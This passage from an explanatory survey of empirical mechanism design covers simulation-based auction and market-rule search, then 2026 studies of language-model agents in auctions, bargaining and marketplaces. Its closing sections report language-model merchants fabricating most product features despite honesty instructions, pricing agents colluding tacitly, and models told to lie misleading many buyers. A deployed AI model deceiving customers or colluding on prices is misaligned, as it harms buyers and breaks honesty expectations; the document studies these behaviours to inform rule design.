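A seller who may keep the item can earn more by refusing to sell when both values are below 1/2, where 2t − 1 is negative. A reserve price of 1/2 does this and raises revenue to 5/12, or about 0.417. The design space's seven parameters do not include a reserve price. This omission cost the seller 0.083, more than the 0.033 lost through imperfect search within the design space.

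When the goal was welfare, meaning the value the recipient places on the item, the search did reach the optimum of 2/3. The researchers required a minimum revenue, because otherwise a design that paid each bidder a billion dollars would count as equally good. The design that the search found gives the item to the higher bidder, and equilibrium bids rise with value, so the item always goes to the bidder who values it most. This design earns the seller about 0.2. Vorobeychik and Reeves calculate that raising the fixed charges could bring in another 0.128 without driving any bidder away, for a total of about 0.33.

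The search for maximum revenue found a design that fell about 10% short of the best possible revenue, although the seven-parameter space contains a design that achieves it. A simple adjustment to the design found by a search with a different objective produces that optimal design.

The search gave a similar result for spiteful bidders, who care about their own profit but also dislike the rival's. The researchers tested a payoff of 5/7 of the bidder's own profit minus 2/7 of the rival's. Spiteful bidders overbid in a Vickrey auction because the losing bid sets the price the winner pays. That auction earns 0.48, but it is not individually rational, because some types of bidder would rather stay out. The search for revenue alone found an individually rational design that earns 0.44. A search for the sum of revenue and welfare found a design that, after a repair to make it individually rational,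 earns 0.52 and also maximizes welfare.

Vorobeychik and colleagues take this as a sign of synergy between the two objectives. They also report much better results after making revenue part of the objective instead of imposing a minimum as a hard constraint. The hard constraints may explain part of the difference. In the revenue search, a design that needs a small flat payment to become acceptable scores minus infinity, so its score doesn't reflect how close it is to being excellent.

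This kind of search shows that a certain score is achievable, but not that it is the best available. The search found the best settings, or nearly the best, in the two-parameter auction, but it missed achievable revenue in the seven-parameter one. The researchers could see the shortfall only because they had a benchmark, which a designer with a new problem will usually lack. They recommend using the search to produce a starting point or to tune a mechanism that theory has already suggested. The experiments also cover only two players, whose payoffs must be piecewise linear for the solver to work.

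The journal version of the paper (2012) extends the framework to worst-case design, which judges a setting by the least favorable combination of private values instead of the average over all of them. This differs from judging a setting by its worst equilibrium. Switching from the average to the worst case can reverse the ranking of two designs. In the shared-good auction, the gap between winner and loser is widest when one person has value 1 and the other 0. The winner then pays 1/3 under the truthful design, for a gap of 1/3, but only 1/6 under the untruthful design that halved the average gap, for a gap of 2/3. A designer worried about the most lopsided case should therefore prefer the truthful design.

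### Choosing candidates more carefully

Annealing makes small random moves and needs many evaluations, which is practical when a solver handles each induced game quickly but not when each candidate θ requires a new round of simulation. Areyan Viqueira and colleagues used Bayesian optimization, a search method for functions that take a lot of computation to evaluate. It fits a statistical model to the settings tried so far and predicts a score, with a margin of uncertainty, for every untried setting. It then evaluates the setting with the largest expected improvement over the best score yet, updates the model and repeats.

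*Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games* reports two tests. The first was to find the best reserve price for a first-price auction with two bidders. The best price is 1/2, which earns revenue of 5/12. Bayesian optimization got close to that revenue in fewer trials than picking reserve prices at random.

The second test was a simulated advertising exchange, in which four agents buy chances to show ads to internet users. Each agent has a campaign that needs a certain number of views from a certain kind of user, and it chooses between two bidding strategies. The designer sets eight reserve prices, one for each combination of gender, age group and income level, to maximize revenue. Each run tried 100 sets of reserve prices, and the results are averages over 30 runs. The computation took about five days on four large machines. Bayesian optimization again ended with higher revenue than random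 search, but it needed many more trials to overtake it than in the simple auction. Nobody knows the true optimum for this exchange, so the test doesn't show how much revenue both methods missed.

Nash equilibria are slow to compute, so the study scores candidates using a looser concept, the strongly connected component. In a graph of strategy profiles, an arrow runs from one profile to another whenever some agent would do at least as well by making that switch. A strongly connected component is a group of profiles in which a path of arrows leads from any member to any other. Such components are quick to find and robust to small payoff errors. The study scores each set of reserve prices by the lowest revenue in any of these groups.

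But every profile belongs to some component, even if it is the only profile in it. The lowest revenue over all components is therefore the lowest revenue over all profiles, a fact used in one of the study's proofs. In effect, the search looked for reserve prices that do well under the worst combination of the two bidding strategies, whether or not any agent would keep to its strategy in that combination. This cautious standard may suit a seller who distrusts predictions of behavior. The experiment therefore tested Bayesian optimization, but not how well it works with equilibrium predictions. According to the study, the method accepts other solution concepts, though using them either makes it slower or weakens its statistical guarantees.

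### How often should a market clear?

A designer with only one number to set may learn more from a plain list of candidate values. Brinkman and Wellman (2017), in *Empirical Mechanism Design for Optimizing Clearing Interval in Frequent Call Markets*, took this approach to studying how often a financial exchange should match orders. Most exchanges match orders continuously, so a trader can profit from being a tiny fraction of a second faster. A call market instead collects orders and matches them together at regular intervals. Several economists have proposed intervals of around a second, without much basis for the exact figure.

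Here θ is the length of the interval. In the simulated market, traders arrive at random times to buy or sell one security. Its value to each trader has a private part and a common part that drifts over time. The drift exposes traders to adverse selection, because an order left waiting may become a bad deal for the trader who placed it, and someone with newer information can then take it. Traders choose among 14 strategies, which differ mainly in how much profit they demand from a trade. Brinkman and Wellman estimated equilibria for continuous trading and for a range of intervals, in markets with 25, 58 and 238 traders.

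When adverse selection was low, longer intervals made the market more efficient up to a point, because pooling orders matches buyers and sellers better. Past that point, efficiency fell sharply as traders ran out of chances to trade. In most of these markets, the best interval recovered about half of the gains from trade that continuous trading lost. The range of good intervals was much wider in markets with many traders. When adverse selection was high, short intervals did no better than continuous trading and long ones did worse.

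The improvement was smaller in equilibrium than when the simulated traders bid their true values, so a designer who assumed honest bidding would have overestimated the benefit of the reform. Brinkman and Wellman also gave the traders a few extra strategies that account for the time left until the next clearing. Most of the equilibria they then found included at least one of these strategies, but market efficiency hardly changed.

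The most useful part of this result is the shape of the curve, which a search that returned only the best interval would not have shown. In a busy market with low adverse selection, the exact interval matters little as long as it is not too long. An exchange that is unsure of its estimates can therefore choose an interval well short of the point where the curve drops and lose almost nothing.

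## When real agents differ from the simulated ones

Empirical mechanism design scores a rule by how agents behave in equilibrium when they can use only the strategies an analyst chose to simulate. If a real agent can earn more with a strategy outside that set, such as FreeAgent's blocking in the supply-chain contest, the score may be based on behavior that agents have no reason to keep up. An analyst can't list everything real agents might do, but can train a program to look for a strategy that beats the estimated equilibrium.

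### Training a challenger

Wright (2016), in *Using Reinforcement Learning to Validate Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, ran such a test on a simulated stock market where 25 traders buy and sell one stock and a market maker stands ready to trade with any of them. Elaine Wah and Wellman had estimated the market's equilibria from 13 trader strategies and up to seven market-maker strategies. Under each trader strategy, a trader demands a profit drawn at random from a fixed range each time it arrives. Wright took one estimated equilibrium from each of three versions of the market, which differed in length and in how often traders arrived.

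If everyone else's strategy stays fixed, finding a best response becomes a learning problem for a single agent. Wright's learner observed how much it would gain by buying or selling immediately and how much time was left. It then chose one of five profit levels to demand, or placed no order. For example, it could demand less profit as time ran out, which none of the 13 strategies could do.

A learner that fails to beat an equilibrium may simply be weak. Wright therefore also trained it against arbitrary mixtures of strategies that were not equilibria. These are the average payoffs for Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, with 95% confidence intervals:

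| Market | Equilibrium payoff | Learner against equilibrium | Arbitrary mixture's payoff | Learner against mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, rare arrivals | 63.7 | 65.6 ± 2.6 | 54.7 | 61.1 ± 2.7 |
| Short, frequent arrivals | 426.7 | 422.7 ± 21 | 431.7 | 471.9 ± 21 |
| Long, rare arrivals | 231.9 | 242.2 ± 13 | 193.5 | 231.9 ± 13 |

The learner beat all three arbitrary mixtures by a statistically significant margin, but it did not beat any of the equilibria by such a margin. A second algorithm, Sarsa, also failed to beat the equilibria, and a third, based on tree search, ran too slowly to give precise results. Wright takes this as strong evidence that the equilibria have low regret, but not as proof, since a learner can miss a profitable strategy. The intervals are also consistent with gains of roughly 4% to 10%, depending on the market, so the test could not have detected a small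 improvement.

One variation produced a much larger gain. In the original model, a coin flip decides whether a trader must buy or sell each time it arrives. When Wright let the learner choose, its payoff in the first market rose to 117.9, almost double the equilibrium payoff. Wright treats this as an unfair advantage that confirms the learner works. But traders on a real exchange choose whether to buy or sell, so a designer might also see the result as a sign of how much a simplifying assumption can leave out.

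When a challenger succeeds, the analyst can add its strategy to the game and solve the game again, as in Li and Wellman's search for mixed equilibria. Wright credits this loop to Julian Schvartzman and Wellman, who used it with Q-learning in 2009.

### One model for every reserve price

Each added strategy enlarges the game, and the designer has to solve a game for every candidate rule. Madelyn Gatchel and Wellman reduce this work in *Learning Bayesian Game Families, with Application to Mechanism Design* by training one neural network on simulations from a range of rules.

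Their example is a sponsored-search auction in which five advertisers bid for four ad slots on a page of search results. A bidder's type consists of the value of a click, between 0 and 25, and a quality score, between 0 and 1, that reflects how likely users are to click the ad. The designer sets a reserve requirement r to maximize revenue in equilibrium. A bidder can win a slot only if its bid times its quality score is at least r.

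Bidding has two rounds. After the first, each bidder learns its tentative slot and the price of every slot if nobody else changes their bid. It can then send a new bid, but it arrives in time only with some probability, so the first bid still matters. Each of the ten strategies pairs one of five opening bids (the bidder's value minus 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8) with either keeping that bid or sending the best reply to the tentative result.

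The network takes r and the other bidders' mix of strategies, and predicts what each of the ten strategies would earn. An analyst can use these predictions to run an equilibrium solver at any r, and needs new simulations only to check the answer. Gatchel and Wellman trained the network on a million simulator queries with r up to 8, then examined 300 values of r up to 15.

They compared two versions of the network. One predicts payoffs averaged over all types. The other also takes the bidder's type, meaning its value and quality score, as input, and the analyst averages its predictions over a thousand or more random types. Both learn from the same simulations, but the second makes better use of them. When a bidder earns a lot because it drew a high value, the extra payoff is noise in the first network's training data, but the second network's inputs include the value that explains it.

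Knowing the type helps most at high reserves. If bidders offer their full value, about 32% can meet a reserve of 8 but only about 9% can meet a reserve of 15, and the few who qualify can earn a great deal. A network given types can learn that value times quality must reach the reserve r, which remains true at reserves outside its training data. The averaging network has to extrapolate a curve from the reserves it was trained on.

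Gatchel and Wellman rejected a candidate equilibrium if fresh simulations showed a regret above 0.01. For reserves up to 8, they rejected fewer than 3% of the candidates with both versions of the network. Beyond 8, they rejected about 2% of the candidates from the network with types and about 44% of those from the averaging network, which did without types. The averaging network also left an average of 69 reserves with no confirmed equilibrium, compared with two for the network with types. Those gaps could have hidden a second revenue peak near r = 11. Results from the network with types ruled out such a peak and showed that revenue levelled off at its maximum for reserves between about 6 and 8.

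The advantage depended on the training data. When Gatchel and Wellman trained both versions only on reserves up to 4 or 5, the two extrapolated about equally well. They suggest this may be partly because the datasets were smaller and the settings had been tuned for the full range.

They also tried local search instead of checking all 300 reserves. With five random starts, hill climbing and simulated annealing evaluated 30% to 50% of the settings and came, on average, within 2.25% of the best revenue on the full grid. The reduction in computation is modest for one parameter, where they could evaluate the full grid anyway. It should matter more with several parameters, because the grid grows exponentially with their number, but they did not test that case.

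### Valid equilibria that disagree, and a strategy that breaks them

The study also found two problems that better payoff predictions do not solve. Networks trained on different datasets sometimes led to different equilibria at the same reserve, and these produced different revenue even though they passed the simulation check. Using the first equilibrium the solver returned was also unreliable, because it could differ between neighboring reserves. Gatchel and Wellman instead averaged revenue over all the confirmed equilibria, and suggest pooling the results of several networks. Judging each reserve by its worst equilibrium gave a more jagged curve than averaging did.

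The other problem is that none of the ten strategies lets bidders choose a recipe to suit their type. Each applies one recipe to every type. "Value minus 4", for example, means an opening bid of 20 for a bidder with a value of 24, and a bid of 0 for one with a value of 3. In the estimated equilibrium, no other recipe does noticeably better on average over all types. But bidders know their own type before they bid, so they can choose a recipe based on it.

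Gatchel and Wellman built a strategy that does this. They divided types into five equally likely groups by value times quality, and in each group used whichever of the ten recipes the network predicted would earn the most. Building it required no new simulation. It raised a bidder's payoff by about 3% or more against the estimated equilibria at the best reserves. The gain exceeded the 0.01 tolerance, so the profiles no longer counted as approximate equilibria once bidders could use this strategy.

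Gatchel and Wellman did not solve the game again with such strategies included, so their best reserves depend on equilibria from which a bidder could profitably deviate. Nobody knows how much revenue would change if the strategies were included. The change might be small, as the change in efficiency was when Brinkman and Wellman gave their traders extra strategies. But one bidder's 3% gain is weak evidence about revenue after all five bidders have adapted. Wright's test could also have missed a gain of that size.

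### Do language models respond to the rules?

The papers that Vorobeychik, Wellman and their co-authors published on this method between 2006 and 2012 do not discuss AI safety. Their agents are mostly bidding and trading programs, and Gatchel and Wellman's 2026 study does not cover language models either. The idea that the method applies to language-model agents is therefore an inference. That inference depends on whether such agents respond to incentives as best responders would, which several groups tested in 2026.

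Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, had language models bid in auctions with three bidders. GPT-4o's bids changed little with the payment rule. On average it bid 82% of its value when the winner paid the highest bid, and 88% when the winner paid the second-highest or third-highest. With evenly spread values, the equilibrium bids under these three rules would be two-thirds of the value, the full value and twice the value, respectively, so a designer who relied on equilibrium play would have predicted all three badly.

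The way the models placed their bids mattered more. In second-price auctions with values up to $49, four models underbid by an average of $0.50 to $5.30. Zhu and colleagues then replaced the sealed bid with a rising price, where the bidder only has to decide whether to stay in. The allocation and payment rule was the same, but the average shortfall fell to between $0.10 and $1.20. In the sealed auction, telling the models that a bid determines whether they win, not what they pay, cut the average error from $3.20 to $1.95. Asking them to think about their rivals' bids increased it.

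All four models date from 2024 and 2025, and Zhu and colleagues chose them because they still made mistakes. More capable models in the same study, including GPT-5, already bid close to their true values.

Two models can differ sharply in how often they bid truthfully under the same rules. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) ran 30 second-price auctions with each of two small open models. The winner bid exactly its value in one auction with Llama 3.1 8B and in all 30 with Llama 4 Scout. The bidder with the highest value won every auction with both models, because the top value was 90 and the next was 65, so bids could be quite inaccurate without changing the winner. A designer who checked only who won would have seen no difference between the models.

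The same two models did worse at bargaining. Two agents divided two goods, and each valued a different good twice as much as the other. Giving each agent its preferred good yields a total value of 400, while splitting both goods evenly yields 300, or 75% of the optimum. When the agents reached a deal, they averaged between 75% and 84% of the optimum, so they captured little of the gain from trading one good for the other.

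Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, found more encouraging results for matching rules, such as those that assign students to schools. These rules generally produced more stable and efficient outcomes than letting the agents negotiate freely. The agents also reported their preferences truthfully much more often than human subjects did in comparable experiments. But the agents were not always more truthful under rules that guarantee truthfulness is optimal than under rules that don't.

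The clearest test of an incentive is the simulated marketplace in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Language-model merchants write product listings, and buyers prefer listings with more attractive features. Under competitive pressure, 63% to 80% of the features the merchants added were false, even though they had been told to be honest. The platform cannot check the listings, so it relies only on customer complaints, some of them mistaken. When complaints exceed the level an honest seller would expect, it lowers the merchant's rating, which reduces the merchant's sales.

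The penalty alone barely changed how much the merchants fabricated. Fabrication fell when Yang and colleagues also used a note, shown after a merchant's rating dropped, to ask it to reconsider whatever might have hurt its reputation and sales. The note did not mention honesty. When it stayed in the merchant's memory, the share of added features that were false fell by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two models that fabricated most, and by 17 and 34 points for the other two. A neutral note shown at the same times had almost no effect.

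So the merchants could respond to the incentive, but only did so when something drew their attention to it. Yang and colleagues conclude that a language model is "not the rational best-responder the theory presumes". Whoever runs the merchant also controls the note, so a platform cannot count on it. Even without the note, the penalty gives buyers some protection, because merchants with low ratings sell less.

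Agents can also depart from a simple equilibrium prediction in ways that benefit them. The survey *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) reports that language models acting as pricing agents reach prices above the competitive level without being instructed to collude, as simpler learning algorithms did before them. A model in which sellers set prices only once would leave out strategies that react to a rival's earlier prices.

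### What the designer would do differently

These findings suggest several changes to the method, though neither Wellman nor Vorobeychik proposed them. The most direct is to run the actual agents under each candidate θ and score their observed play instead of the estimated equilibrium s*(θ). The designer would then also have to include the wording of the rules and the bid format in θ, since both changed behavior in the auction experiments. The results would hold only for the agents tested. Albayaydh and Zhao warn that replacing the model behind an agent can change its negotiating behavior without any visible sign, and they recommend checking again after each change.

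Observed play is also weak evidence of how agents will behave once they have time to adapt. To account for adaptation, the designer can add strategies found by training, as Schvartzman and Wellman did. Language models can supply such strategies too. In *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Hao, Ding and colleagues (2026) review work in which models improve their strategies by playing against copies of themselves. They also describe a framework that treats the choice of a reasoning prompt as the strategy. The equilibria of this framework can differ from the Nash equilibria of the original game.

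A designer who doesn't know which prediction will hold can test each rule against several. If B is a set of behavioral models, such as the current agents, trained challengers and equilibrium players, a cautious designer would choose the θ that maximizes

min over b in B of W(b(θ), θ)

where b(θ) is the play that model b predicts under θ. This protects only against the behaviors in B, so it makes the problem of missing strategies smaller without removing it.

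Equilibrium analysis is still useful when no current agent plays an equilibrium, because it can reveal rules that agents could exploit. If a simulated agent profits from a loophole, the loophole exists in the simulated market, even if the list of strategies is incomplete. Real agents may overlook it at first and find it later, as the supply-chain entrants did with first-day buying. Failing to find a loophole in simulation is much weaker evidence that the rules are safe. The more capable models bid almost truthfully, which suggests that equilibrium predictions may become more accurate in simple auctions as models improve.

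An agent that plays badly can do more damage than one that exploits the rules perfectly. Yang and colleagues calculated what a fully rational liar would do in their marketplace. It would fabricate just enough to keep complaints at the level the platform forgives, misleading about 2% of buyers. When they told language models to use the same trick, the models lied far too much, lost their reputations, and misled 24% to 35% of buyers. A platform that tested its penalty only against the rational liar would have underestimated the harm by a factor of ten or more.
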